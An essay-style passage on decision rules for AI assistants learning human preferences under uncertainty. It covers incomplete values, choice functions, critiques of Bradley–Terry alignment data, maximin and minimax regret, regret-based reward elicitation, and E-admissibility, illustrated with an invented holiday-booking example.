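The last two rows can lead to different choices. Suppose that Alice, who this time is sure what she wants, is planning a week in a mountain hut with her sister Clara. Alice wants to climb, which is worth 10 to her if the sun shines and 0 if it rains. Clara wants to read by the fire, which is worth 10 to her if it rains and 0 if the sun shines. Alice puts the chance of sun at 80%, and Clara puts it at 20%. The alternative is the city break with theatre tickets, worth 6 to each of them.

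| Value of the mountain week | Wants to climb | Wants to read |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of sun | 8 (Alice) | 2 |
| 20% chance of sun | 2 | 8 (Clara) |

Both sisters prefer the mountains, but Levi's cross product rule combines every permissible probability with every permissible utility function, so all four cells count. The city break is better in two of them, so the rule permits it even though neither sister would pick it.

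Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995) want to preserve shared preferences. In *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, they restate their theorem about two people who have different probabilities and different utilities but agree about the order of at least one pair of prizes. The only combinations of a probability distribution and a utility function that preserve every strict preference these people share are the two they started with, so any compromise loses at least one shared preference. If the sisters split the difference, with a 50% chance of sun and a value of 5 for either kind of weather, the mountain week is worth 5 and loses to the city break. The set of acceptable combinations therefore consists of two isolated points, and standard proof methods that rely on convexity fail.

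Levi (1999) accepts the mathematics but rejects the demand behind it. In *Value Commitments, Value Conflict, and the Separability of Belief and Value*, he traces the dispute to how far belief and value can be separated. He thinks probabilities should depend on evidence, so the sisters' disagreement about what makes a good holiday shouldn't affect which weather forecasts they take seriously. Seidenfeld and colleagues start with preferences and derive probabilities and utilities from them, which naturally yields pairs of the two.

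The sisters agree only because they disagree about the weather. A forecast they both trusted would settle that disagreement. If it gave an 80% chance of sun, Clara's value for the mountains would drop to 2. An assistant that can get such a forecast has good reason to side with Levi. If there is no forecast and the sisters must book today, overruling a choice they both favour is much harder to defend.

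Separating belief from taste also causes trouble for a learner. If Alice refuses to pay much for a sunny-day excursion, she may think sun unlikely, or she may care less about excursions on sunny days. As Nau explains, the usual methods of inferring probabilities from choices assume that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the circumstances in which it occurs, and choices can't test that assumption. Benavoli and colleagues avoid this problem by learning a utility for each action as a whole, without splitting it into belief and taste. But an assistant that learns Alice's utility for the mountain week this way adopts her weather forecast along with her love of climbing. Benavoli and colleagues recognize that a person and a machine with different beliefs may choose differently even if their tastes agree, and leave the problem to future work.

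### Incomparable or equal?

If Alice won't pick between the trek and the beach, she may be indifferent between them or unable to compare them. A slight improvement to one option can distinguish the two cases. If the beach comes with a free massage, worth 0.5 by either standard, she clearly prefers it to the beach without one. If she were indifferent between the trek and the plain beach, she would also have to prefer the improved beach to the trek, so if she still can't choose between those two, she was not indifferent.

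With the massage, the beach is worth 0.5 by one of her standards and 10.5 by the other. The trek is still worth 10 by the first and 0 by the second, so the standards still disagree about which is better. The beach would be better by both only if the improvement were worth more than 10. If she can't choose between two city breaks that are both worth 4 by both standards, adding the massage to one makes it the better choice.

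Seidenfeld and colleagues define incomparability and indifference with the same contrast. Two options are incomparable if neither is preferred. Indifference also requires them to be interchangeable, so that replacing one with the other in any gamble leaves every comparison unchanged. One of their examples, recast as a choice of holidays, shows how much the two ideas can differ. Someone prefers a world tour to a city break and a city break to staying at home, but her values leave entirely open where the city break falls between the other two. She is offered a lottery that gives her the world tour with some probability and otherwise leaves her at home. She can't rank the lottery against the city break whether the chance of the tour is 1% or 99%, although she prefers the 99% lottery to the 1% lottery.

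The test has a weakness, because people also fail to notice small differences. Benavoli and colleagues describe a person with one utility function who can tell two options apart only if their utilities differ by more than a threshold σ. Suppose σ is 1, the trek is worth 5 to her and the beach 4.5. She can't choose between them, and she still can't if a massage worth 1.2 is added to the beach, because the gap is then 0.7. But she does notice the massage when comparing the beach with and without it, so the test can't distinguish her from someone with two conflicting standards.

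A larger improvement can distinguish poor discernment from conflicting values. If a person with poor discernment couldn't tell which option was better, the beach was at most σ worse than the trek, so improving it by more than 2σ must make it noticeably better. For her, that means an improvement worth more than 2, while Alice, with her two standards, needs more than 10. The test should therefore increase the improvement in steps and record the point at which the choice becomes clear. That point should be similar for every pair of options if the cause is poor discernment, but higher for pairs that trade off more of one good against another if the cause is conflicting values.

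### Learning from people who can't choose

Benavoli and colleagues use choice functions to let people answer that they can't choose. A choice function takes a menu of options and returns the ones the person doesn't reject. If Alice can't choose between the trek and the beach, the function returns both from a menu of those two. Benavoli and colleagues consider several rules that might generate such answers. The rules give the following results for Alice's original four options.

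| Rule | Options Alice keeps |
|---|---|
| Keep what is best by a single utility function (here, adventure) | Trek |
| Reject an option only if some other option is better by every function | Trek, beach, city break |
| Keep an option if it is best by at least one function | Trek, beach |

All three rules satisfy a minimal test of consistency, path independence. Alice ends up with the same options whether she considers the whole menu at once or first narrows down one part of it and then compares what is left of that part with the rest. The last two rules give the same answer for any menu of two options if no two options tie, so an assistant that only asks about pairs can't find out which of these two rules she follows.

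The learner must recover a vector of utilities for every option, with one number for each of Alice's standards. Benavoli and colleagues start with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions, which here typically gives similar utilities to options with similar descriptions. Each of Alice's answers then rules out some functions. If she picks the city break over the voucher, the city break must be higher by both standards. If she keeps both the trek and the beach, each must be higher than the other by one standard. The learner can use the resulting posterior to predict what she would keep from a new menu.

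They tried this on a simulated person with two utility functions over options, each described by a single number between 1 and 9. Option 2.8, for example, had utilities of 7.25 and 1.79, and option 6.8 had 9.47 and 3.05, so the person chose 6.8. Between 6.8 and 5.2, which had utilities of 9.1 and 8.88, she kept both because each was better on one function. From 100 such choices among 60 options, the learner recovered the shape of both functions, but only up to a rescaling that preserves the order of the options, because error-free choices reveal no more than that. So the learner can find out that Alice has two standards and how each ranks the holidays, but it can't tell whether a city break is worth 4 or 6. An assistant needs further information to apply Levi's distinction between second best and second worst. Jansen and colleagues allow for this by recording comparisons of strength alongside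 the ranking, such as "going from the voucher to the trek would please me more than going from the voucher to the city break".

This learner has a single, precise prior. Critics of assistance games have argued that an AI should learn with credal sets (sets of probabilities) because it may lack the information for precise probabilities. Benavoli and colleagues reply that this confuses how a machine learns with what it learns about. A precise Bayesian can study a person whose preferences are incomplete, just as the assistant can assign probabilities to biographical claims about Alice. The reply is right, but it doesn't remove the reasons for using a credal set, since somebody still has to choose the Gaussian process and the number of utility functions.

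### What forced choices do to the data

Most preference data come from people who had to pick. Benavoli and colleagues model what an undecided person does when she must. She forms a weighted average of her utility functions, but the weight isn't fixed. It varies around some typical value *t*, and she settles on a fresh one each time, following a beta distribution whose strength *s* measures how steady she is. Write Δ₁ and Δ₂ for the amounts by which option *x* beats option *y* on her two functions. For large *s*, they prove that the probability of her picking *x* is approximately

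$$P(x \succ y) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{t\,\Delta_1 + (1-t)\,\Delta_2}{\tau\,\lvert \Delta_1 - \Delta_2 \rvert}\right), \qquad \tau^2 = \frac{t(1-t)}{s}$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 through 0.5 to 1. The top of the fraction is the gap between the options at her typical weight. The bottom acts as noise, and it grows as the two functions disagree more about the choice.

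Suppose that Alice typically puts a weight of 0.6 on adventure and that *s* is 24, which makes τ equal to 0.1.

| Choice | Δ₁ (adventure) | Δ₂ (rest) | Gap at typical weight | Picks the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trek or beach | 10 | −10 | 2 | 84% |
| Trek or city break | 6 | −4 | 2 | 98% |
| City break or voucher | 2 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| City break or beach | 4 | −6 | 0 | 50% |

Alice makes no mistakes in this example, and when her two standards agree, she gives the same answer every time. A learner that assumes she has one utility function will still treat her reversals as errors. Benavoli and colleagues connect this to oversight. In their model, a machine that ignores its own uncertainty has no reason to defer to someone who seems error-prone.

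The learner also gets her values wrong. A Boltzmann model with a fixed β treats consistent choices as strong preferences. It would infer from the 98% that the trek beats the city break by more than twice as much as it beats the beach, though the two gaps are equal at her typical weight. It would therefore rank the beach above the city break and predict that she picks the beach 89% of the time, when she actually picks it half the time.

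On this basis, Benavoli and colleagues call the current procedure for aligning language models "flawed from the start". An annotator who can't rank a frank answer against a kind one might pick each half the time. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the two answers equal scores, in effect treating an incomparable pair as equally good. If someone corrects a misspelling in the kind answer, the model ranks it first, even though the annotator is as undecided as before.

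The harm this does depends on how often annotators see such pairs, which the proof can't establish. Forcing a choice between a correct answer and a wrong one does no harm. The worry is most serious for comparisons in which values such as honesty and kindness conflict, and these are presumably the comparisons that developers most want to use to learn about values. Letting annotators answer that they can't choose would be a modest change to the procedure, but tired or lazy annotators will use the option to avoid thinking.

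### Unsettled, or merely unknown?

A sceptic can accept all these observations and still deny that anyone's values are incomplete. On this view, Alice has one utility function, which she may not know well and may apply carelessly, and the right response is to keep estimating it. The formula for forced choices is consistent with this view, since it describes someone with a single function, the average at her typical weight, plus noise that is larger for some pairs than for others. Forced choices between pairs can therefore be evidence against *constant* noise without refuting the single function.

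Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, discusses the same dispute about beliefs. Levi's opponents assume there is one hidden distribution, while Levi allows several. The two views predict different choices, and the argument also applies to values.

Alice judges holidays by two standards, her wish for rest and her taste for adventure. If she is choosing between the trek and the plain city break, she may take the city break because it is more restful. If she is choosing between the beach and the city break, she may take the city break because it is more adventurous. But when all three are available, neither standard ranks the city break first, and neither does any average of the two. Now suppose she picks one of the standards at random for each choice, with equal probability. She then takes the city break half the time from each of these pairs and never from the full menu.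 Someone with one utility function and Boltzmann noise who took the city break half the time from each pair would value all three options equally, and so would take it a third of the time from the full menu.

This pattern would rule out a single function with ordinary noise, but not a woman who definitely wants adventure on some days and rest on others, since she would make the same choices as an undecided person. Repeating the questions within an hour might distinguish the two, because her preference would stay the same over that time while an undecided person could keep reversing. Showing people their reversals might also help. Someone who had made a mistake should want to correct it, whereas someone with conflicting values could stand by both answers.

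Experience provides another test. If Alice is unsure whether she would enjoy a trek, a weekend in the hills should help her decide, and she should be willing to give something up for the chance. If she already knows both kinds of holiday well, as the man with the job offer and the ageing parents knew his situation, she has little left to find out. The sceptic may be right that more reflection would eventually settle the matter, but a preference Alice would form next year won't help her much in booking a holiday now, and she might form different preferences depending on how she reflected.

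The assistant can treat "Alice is unsettled" as one more hypothesis about her, without first settling the philosophical question. Suppose it gives this a prior of 0.2, with 0.4 each for a settled wish for adventure and a settled wish for rest, and that an unsettled Alice buys either magazine with probability 0.5. After five climbing magazines and five spa magazines, the probability that she is unsettled is 0.70. The assistant could instead ask her once which holiday she wants and allow her to say that she can't choose. If unsettled customers say this 80% of the time and settled ones 10%, that answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.67, almost as high as the ten purchases did. The purchases are also weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, because Alice might have a definite preference about holidays but buy magazines at random. An even split is exactly as likely under this hypothesis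 as it is if she is unsettled, so the assistant could not distinguish the two by observing more purchases.

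## Guarding against the worst case: maximin and minimax regret

With priors for H1 from 0.3 to 0.7, and before Alice buys her magazine, the trek and the beach are each worth from 3 to 7 and the city break exactly 4. To book anything, the assistant needs a rule for comparing such ranges. Maximin and minimax regret both compare options by how badly they could turn out. (The figures for Alice, and for the options X and Y below, are invented.)

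Under maximin, the assistant chooses the option with the highest lower expectation:

$$\max_a \; \min_{P \in C} \; E_P[a]$$

Decision theorists call this Γ-maximin when C is a credal set. The city break is the best choice under this rule because it is worth at least 4, while the trek and the beach could each be worth only 3.

Minimax regret starts from a different quantity. The regret of an option under a prior is its shortfall from whatever would have been best under that prior. The assistant chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest:

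$$\min_a \; \max_{P \in C} \left( \max_b E_P[b] - E_P[a] \right)$$

If the right prior is 0.3, the trek is worth 3 and the beach 7, so booking the trek means a regret of 4. The regret of the city break is never more than 3, so it is also the choice under minimax regret.

Both rules also work on a set of reward functions without probabilities. The assistant then looks at each option's utility under each function, which is equivalent to allowing every prior from 0 to 1.

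| Option | Lowest value, priors 0.3 to 0.7 | Largest regret, priors 0.3 to 0.7 | Lowest value, H1 or H2 | Largest regret, H1 or H2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trek | 3 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Beach | 3 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| City break | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Voucher | 2 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Coin toss between trek and beach | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

After the purchase of the climbing magazine, the trek is best under every prior in the credal set, so both rules select it. The two right-hand columns don't change, because a set of reward functions shrinks only when evidence excludes some of them, and the purchase doesn't exclude H2.

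The coin toss has an expected value of 5 under every prior, so an assistant that may randomize should toss the coin under either rule. This is awkward for rules that are meant to be cautious, because whichever hypothesis is true, the toss gives Alice an even chance of a holiday that is worth nothing to her, while the city break gives her 4 for certain. The assistant also has to commit in advance to following the coin. If the coin selects the trek, the lower expectation is now 3, so under maximin it should ignore the coin and book the city break.

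### The axioms behind maximin

One justification for ranking options by their lower expectations is that the rule follows from certain assumptions about preferences, as Gilboa and Schmeidler showed in *Maxmin expected utility* (1989). Several of these assumptions are standard: a person can rank any two options, her rankings are never circular, tiny changes in the odds don't cause sudden reversals, and she never prefers an option that is worse whatever the facts turn out to be.

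The remaining two concern mixtures, which are like coin tosses between options. Uncertainty aversion means that if she is indifferent between two options, she likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. For example, the trek and the beach score 3 each, and a coin toss between them scores 5. Certainty-independence means that mixing two options in the same proportion with a sure thing leaves their order unchanged. The city break scores 4 and the trek scores 3. If the assistant replaces each with an even chance of itself or the voucher, the scores fall to 3 and 2.5, and the city break still ranks higher.

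Expected utility theory has a stronger requirement, that the order of two options stay the same when both are mixed with *any* option. Maximin violates it, because the trek and the beach tie at 3, but mixing each equally with the beach turns the trek into the coin toss, worth 5, and leaves the beach at 3. People who choose the known odds in both of Ellsberg's pairs violate the stronger requirement in the same way.

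Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone who satisfies their axioms chooses as if she had a convex set of priors and ranked options by their lowest expected utility across the set. Unless she is indifferent between all options, her preferences determine the set uniquely. But a set inferred from her choices need not match what she knows. A timid person with good evidence and a bold person with poor evidence could reveal the same set.

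The theorem is also harder to apply to values than it looks. It requires a sure thing to be worth the same in every state of the world. $100 qualifies when the states are colours of ball, but it's unclear what would qualify when they are hypotheses about what Alice wants, because those hypotheses disagree about what things are worth to her. In the table, the city break is worth 4 under both hypotheses by assumption.

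### How much caution is too much?

Suppose a holiday is worth 1,000 if Alice wants adventure and 1.9 if she wants rest. An assistant that applies maximin to the two reward functions will choose a voucher worth 2 instead. This seems absurd, but it happens partly because the set puts no lower bound on the probability that Alice wants adventure. If the priors for adventure range from 0.3 to 0.7, the lower expectation of the holiday is about 301, far more than the voucher is worth. A designer who can defend even a loose lower bound on that probability avoids the most extreme caution.

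Minimax regret sensibly picks the holiday here without using any probabilities, because the holiday can fall short of the voucher by at most 0.1, while the voucher can fall short of the holiday by as much as 998. The rule counts an option as bad under a reward function only if another option would have done better under the same function. Critics still find the rule too cautious and argue that a person who has to act might as well form her own probabilities and maximize expected utility.

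In *Constraint-based optimization and utility elicitation using the minimax decision criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) answer this criticism for software that makes recommendations to many different users. They use "regret" to mean the software's possible error about the user, not a feeling. They argue that a reasonable prior over the utility functions of a wide range of people is hard to construct, and that computing with one requires approximations that weaken the case for calling the method correct. Bounds on utilities are easier to obtain. I think this is right where people can state bounds with confidence. But a bound assigns zero probability to everything beyond it, so a careless bound can do more harm than a careless prior.

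Boutilier and colleagues also value the guarantee. If the largest regret of the city break is 3, its expected shortfall is at most 3 under any prior in the set. A recommendation that is good on average is "cold comfort" to a user for whom it turns out badly. They mention procurement clients who complained that they might be missing savings, even when the odds were low, and wanted assurance that the amount was limited. That makes sense for a company with one large contract to award, but it is less persuasive for an assistant that makes thousands of small bookings, where good and bad luck mostly cancel out.

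Finally, they reply that the caution can be temporary, because asking the user a few questions can reduce the maximum regret to almost zero. This requires a user who is available and answers reliably.

Some recent experiments measure how much reward an agent gives up by being cautious, though the agent in them knows the reward function and is unsure about the world instead. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of agents whose hypotheses may leave parts of the world unspecified. Such an agent judges each policy by the worst result its hypotheses allow. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a simple agent of this kind and tested it on slot machines with two arms. One arm gives a point 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a "risky" world, the better arm also has a small chance of taking away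 1,000 points. The agent had ordinary probabilities for which arm was better, but none for whether the world was risky.

| Agent | Median regret, 99% of worlds risky | Median regret, 99% of worlds safe |
|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 39.6 |
| Bayesian, prior of 1% for a risky world | 609.6 | 0.4 |

A Bayesian agent with a prior of 99% for a risky world did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent when that prior was correct. So the infra-Bayesian agent gains only when the Bayesian's prior is badly wrong, and it loses about 39 points when the 1% prior is right. Going by these medians, its caution is worthwhile if the chance of being in the mostly risky setting is above about 6%. This is a sensible way to decide whether to build such an agent, but it requires the kind of probability the agent was designed to do without.

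In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) study how hard it is to compute what such an agent should do. In their setting, the true hypothesis assigns each action a credal set of possible outcomes, and an adversary picks from that set. The learner knows the reward for every outcome but not which hypothesis is true. For one class of problems, they give an efficient algorithm whose total regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so average regret per round shrinks towards zero. They measure this regret against the best *guarantee* available to someone who knew the true hypothesis, which is an easier standard than the best result in hindsight. They also prove that several slightly more general classes are NP-hard, which is strong evidence that no efficient algorithm exists for them.

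### The zero and the unit

A point from the slot machine is worth the same in a safe world as in a risky one, but different value hypotheses don't share a common unit of utility. This affects maximin and minimax regret differently. Suppose Alice's reward function is either U₁ or U₂, and the assistant has to choose between X and Y. The table lists each option's utility under U₁ and then under U₂.

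| Version of U₂ | X | Y | Choice under maximin | Choice under minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10, 1 | 2, 2 | Y | X |
| Add 2 | 10, 3 | 2, 4 | X | X |
| Multiply by 20 | 10, 20 | 2, 40 | X | Y |

In the original version, X might be worth only 1, while Y is sure to be worth 2, so maximin favours Y. But choosing X can cost Alice at most 1, and choosing Y can cost her 8, so minimax regret favours X. Adding 2 to both utilities under U₂ reverses the choice under maximin. It doesn't affect regret, which depends only on differences. Multiplying them by 20 raises the possible cost of choosing X to 20 and reverses the choice under minimax regret. (It also reverses the choice under maximin, in the opposite direction.)

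A woman whose reward function is U₂ would behave identically in all three rows. She would take Y over X, and she would accept and refuse the same gambles. Error-free choices therefore don't determine the zero or the unit of a reward function, and the assistant could not learn which row it is in from any number of them.

Mistakes supply part of the missing information. Under the Boltzmann model, their frequency reveals differences in utility, which are all that minimax regret needs. It doesn't reveal the zero of the utility scale, because a constant added to every option's utility cancels out of the formula. The unit is also only as reliable as the estimate of β, since a person who rarely reverses herself may care a great deal about the choice or may just be careful. Confusing the two doesn't matter for an assistant that maximizes a single reward function, but it can mislead one that compares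 regrets across several.

Expected utility also depends on the choice of units. If U₁ and U₂ are equally probable, X averages 5.5 and Y averages 2, but after the multiplication X averages 15 and Y averages 21. Adding a constant to either function does not change which option has the higher average. Minimax regret is therefore no worse than averaging in this respect, but maximin is worse than both because adding a constant can change which option it selects.

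Replacing the set of reward functions with a credal set doesn't fix maximin. Suppose that people who want rest are generally more contented, and the designer therefore adds 10 to the value of every option under H2. With priors from 0.3 to 0.7, the trek now has an expected value of exactly 10, while the lower expectations of the city break and the beach are 7 and 6. The assistant switches from the city break to the trek, although Alice's choices under each hypothesis would be the same as before.

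One remedy is a convention that gives the worst option 0 and the best option 10 under each hypothesis, as in Alice's original table. This assumes that the choice matters equally to her whichever hypothesis is true, which may be reasonable for holidays but would be strange if one hypothesis were that she is allergic to bee stings and the other that she slightly dislikes honey. The convention also makes every number depend on which options are available. If only X and Y are available, X gets 10 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second, and Y gets the reverse, so neither maximin nor minimax regret can separate them.

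Boutilier and colleagues explain why a designer can't work with rankings alone and needs numbers. If the system knew a user's complete ranking of sure outcomes, it could take the top one. When it knows only part of the ranking, it may have to recommend something that isn't the best, and a ranking can't show how much worse that is than the best option.

Minimax regret depends on which options are available, even when everyone agrees on the scale. Suppose the assistant knows only that Alice's reward function is H1 or H2, and that the beach is fully booked. The trek can then be worse than the city break by at most 4, and the city break can be worse than the trek by 6, so the assistant books the trek. If a place at the beach becomes free, the trek's largest regret rises to 10, and the assistant books the city break instead. Boutilier and colleagues list this dependence on irrelevant alternatives,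 here a beach holiday that the assistant never books, among the known difficulties of the rule. A travel company could exploit this dependence by adding holidays that nobody will book, even if one counts the beach as relevant because it determines how much Alice loses if she wants rest.

### Regret as a guide to what to ask

Minimax regret came into reward learning largely as a way to choose questions. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, considered a system that acts over many steps and doesn't know the user's reward for each action in each situation, only an upper and a lower bound. They describe the problem as a game. The system picks a policy. An adversary then picks a reward function within the bounds, and with it the policy that is best for that function, so as to make the system's shortfall as large as possible:

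$$\min_{f} \; \max_{r} \; \max_{g} \; \left( r \cdot g - r \cdot f \right)$$

Here *f* is the system's policy and *g* is the adversary's. Each is written as a list of how often the policy leads to each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Multiplying each entry by the matching reward in *r* and adding the results gives the policy's total value.

The adversary must keep the same reward function throughout. Solving the problem one step at a time, as is possible for some maximin problems, would in effect let the adversary change what the user wants from step to step. Regan and Boutilier instead solve the whole game iteratively. The system finds the best policy against a short list of reward functions, then searches for the permitted function that gives this policy the largest regret. If that regret exceeds the maximum the system had calculated, the system adds the function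 to the list and tries again. Otherwise, the policy is optimal.

If the remaining regret is too high, the system asks a bound query of the form "Is this reward at least *b*?" People find it hard to put numbers on what they want, but a standard gamble can turn the question into a choice. To find out whether the trek is worth at least 5, the system asks Alice whether she would rather have the trek or an even chance of getting something worth 10 or something worth 0.

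The regret calculation helps the system decide what to ask about. Suppose the trek is worth between 0 and 10 to Alice, the city break between 3 and 5, and a camping weekend between −20 and 2. A simple strategy is to ask about the option with the widest interval, which is the camping weekend. The answer would be useless, since the city break is better even if camping is worth 2. Regan and Boutilier's preferred strategy multiplies the width of each interval by how often the system's current policy, or the adversary's, would lead to that reward. The system would currently book the trek, which can fall short by at most 5, and the adversary would choose the city break. The trek has the wider interval of the two, so the system asks whether the trek is worth at least 5. If it is, the trek is certainly a best choice and the system can stop asking. If it isn't, the system books the city break, with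 a regret of at most 2.

Regan and Boutilier tested this on 20 randomly generated problems with 50 unknown rewards each. A computer answered the questions correctly from the true rewards. On average, the system had a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions and could prove that its policy was optimal after fewer than 100. It asked no questions about most rewards and up to eight about a few important ones. At the end, the intervals' total width was still 67.8% of the original. Always asking about the widest interval instead reduced it to 15.6%, but lowered regret more slowly.

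After the first few rounds, systems that used maximin to choose both policies and questions had worse guarantees than regret-based systems, even by maximin's own measure. Their questions were less informative. On a problem about dividing computing resources between two servers, with 900 unknown rewards, the regret-based system had almost no regret left after 200 questions. Its questions had covered 12% of the rewards, compared with 68% for the maximin system. Regan and Boutilier (2010) explain in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* that regret indicates how much the system could gain from further information, which a lower expectation does not.

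Exact minimax regret is NP-hard to compute in these problems. The 2010 paper made the calculation about ten times faster on small problems by restricting the adversary to policies that are best for some permitted reward function. The number of such policies depends mainly on how many features the reward has. Increasing the number of situations from 4 to 64 raised the average from about 3 policies to 11. Increasing the number of unknown reward parameters from 2 to 8 raised the average from 2 to 6,116, and the time to list them from one second to more than 21 hours. This suggests that the method would be hard to apply to human values in general, which surely have more than eight features.

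The method did become fast enough for a realistic task. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier applied it to a system that guides people with dementia through everyday tasks such as handwashing. The system can wait, give prompts of increasing intrusiveness or call a caregiver, and it has to learn from the caregiver how to weigh progress against independence. The reward had 12 unknown parameters. The system could work within seconds because it kept fewer than 5% of the adversary's possible policies and replaced them while it waited for answers. In simulations, about 12 questions cut the upper bound on its regret to a fifth, and about 60 were enough to find the optimal policy.

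All these results depend on correct answers, because a single wrong "yes" can permanently exclude the true reward function. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to later work. They suggest taking "I'm not sure" to mean that the reward lies close to the number in the question. That would be a mistake with a person who can't compare the two options because her values conflict, since she may give that answer over a wide range of numbers.

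### Worst case or average?

Bound queries produce one kind of feasible set, and demonstrations and comparisons produce others. Lazzati and Metelli generalized the worst-case approach to all of them. In their framework, the designer first says what the learned reward is for, and expresses failure at that task as a loss L(r, x), where *r* is the true reward function and *x* is whatever the system outputs. The system then chooses the output whose largest loss over the feasible set F is smallest:

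$$\min_{x} \; \max_{r \in F} \; L(r, x)$$

If the task is planning, *x* is a policy, the loss is its regret, and this is minimax regret again. The minimum measures how poorly the feedback suits the task. If it is too high, the system needs more feedback or the designer has to accept a weaker guarantee.

The right output can depend heavily on the task. Suppose the assistant has to report a reward function for Alice, and the loss is its distance from the true one. The best report is halfway between H1 and H2, with 5 for the trek, 5 for the beach, 4 for the city break and 2 for the voucher. This function isn't in the feasible set, since it matches neither hypothesis. Lazzati and Metelli find this counterintuitive, as other methods all look for a function inside the set. The function is also a poor basis for booking, because it ranks the trek and the beach highest, but each has a largest regret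 of 10, against 6 for the city break.

Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles one task, estimating how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. It finds the largest and smallest values of this preference, M and m, over the feasible set and reports the midpoint, (M + m)/2, so the error is at most (M − m)/2. With limited data, Rob-ReL has to estimate the set as well. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, the error exceeds the best possible worst-case error by no more than a chosen tolerance ε, and that Rob-ReL's estimate of that worst-case error is also within ε. The data and computing time required grow only polynomially with the size of the problem and with 1/ε. The proof assumes that some reward function satisfies every piece of feedback by some margin, and the smaller that margin is, the more data Rob-ReL needs.

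One example of Rob-ReL uses a simulated person who drives down a three-lane road and values the balls, squares and triangles on it at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Without knowing these values, the system has to estimate from six pieces of feedback how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. The feasible set allowed anything from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL's estimate was the midpoint, 0.2, with an error of at most 0.82. A method that picked an arbitrary function from the set could have been wrong by 1.64. Rob-ReL halves the worst-case error, but its guarantee is still not much use here, because the range includes zero and the system can't be sure which way she would rather steer. The example also used exact policies and exact knowledge of the road, so it didn't test learning from limited data.

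Lazzati and Metelli (2025) soon proposed a less cautious approach in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, for a system that watches an expert in one environment and has to act in another. They object that worst-case methods can be too conservative and are generally hard to compute. They also point out that the feasible set is unbounded here. If a reward function makes the expert's behaviour optimal, so does the same function multiplied by 1,000, and the possible regret is then 1,000 times as large. Without a limit, every policy has infinite regret in the worst case, which is a more severe form of the missing-unit problem. The usual solution is to admit only rewards between −1 and 1, but nobody knows what bias this limit introduces.

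Their alternative is to average over the feasible set. As with Alice's flat priors, the average depends on what the weights are flat over. With equal weights on all rewards between −1 and 1, a randomly drawn reward function is more likely to make some policies optimal than others. Lazzati and Metelli therefore construct a prior under which the expert is equally likely to demonstrate any policy. They use it to treat policies evenly, without claiming that it describes real experts, and acknowledge that the evenness may not carry over to the new environment.

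A system that averages in this way only has to plan with the average reward function in the feasible set, called the centroid. If the expert always acts optimally, the centroid gives a reward of 1 to the action the expert took in each situation they visited and 0 to all the others. For a Boltzmann expert, the reward of an action is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the expert's most likely action. A system can calculate both from demonstrations alone, without the slow sampling that earlier Bayesian methods need. In the original environment, a policy that is optimal for the centroid is also optimal for the expert's true reward function, provided the assumed model of the expert is correct.

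In a new environment, the centroid mostly rewards repeating what the expert did. Lazzati and Metelli tested it in a grid world where actions had new effects, such as moving the agent right instead of left. Under the resulting policies, the agent tried to repeat the expert's actions in the places the expert had been. This could be quite wrong for a person. Suppose Alice always flies to the mountains because the train stops halfway. If the railway company extends the line, the centroid still gives a reward of 1 to flying and 0 to taking the train, so the assistant keeps booking flights, even if she dislikes flying and only wanted to reach the mountains.

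## Rules that permit several actions: maximality and E-admissibility

Before Alice buys her magazine, maximin and minimax regret both lead the assistant to book the city break, although under every prior, either the trek or the beach has a higher expected value. If the probability of H1 is *p*, the trek is worth 10*p* and the beach 10(1 − *p*), so one of them is always worth at least 5, while the city break is worth 4.

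Other rules for credal sets don't try to single out one action. The assistant uses them to throw out the options it can't defend, and it may then choose any that remain. The rules differ in what it takes to throw an option out:

- Interval dominance: reject an option if its upper expectation is below another option's lower expectation.
- Maximality: reject an option if some one other option is better under every prior in the set.
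- E-admissibility: reject an option unless it is best under at least one prior in the set.

The table applies them to Alice's holidays with priors from 0.3 to 0.7. It adds a harder trek, worth 11 under H1 and −3 under H2. (All the holiday figures are made up for the purpose.)

| Option | Expected utility | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trek | 3 to 7 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
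| Beach | 3 to 7 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| City break | 4 | Keep | Keep | Reject |
| Harder trek | 1.2 to 6.8 | Keep | Reject | Reject |
| Voucher | 2 | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The voucher fails every test because the city break is certain to be worth more. The harder trek survives interval dominance because its range overlaps the others. But the ordinary trek beats it by 3 − 4*p*, which is positive for every prior in the set. Comparing ranges misses this because it in effect allows a different prior for each trek.

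The city break separates maximality from E-admissibility. It beats the trek by 4 to 3 under a prior of 0.3, and it beats the beach by 4 to 3 under a prior of 0.7. No single rival is better throughout, so the assistant keeps it under maximality. But each of those priors has another favourite, and E-admissibility requires one prior that ranks the city break above everything else. In symbols, an option *a* survives if

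$$\text{maximality:}\quad \text{for every } b \text{ there is a } P \in C \text{ with } E_P[a] \ge E_P[b]$$

$$\text{E-admissibility:}\quad \text{there is a } P \in C \text{ with } E_P[a] \ge E_P[b] \text{ for every } b$$

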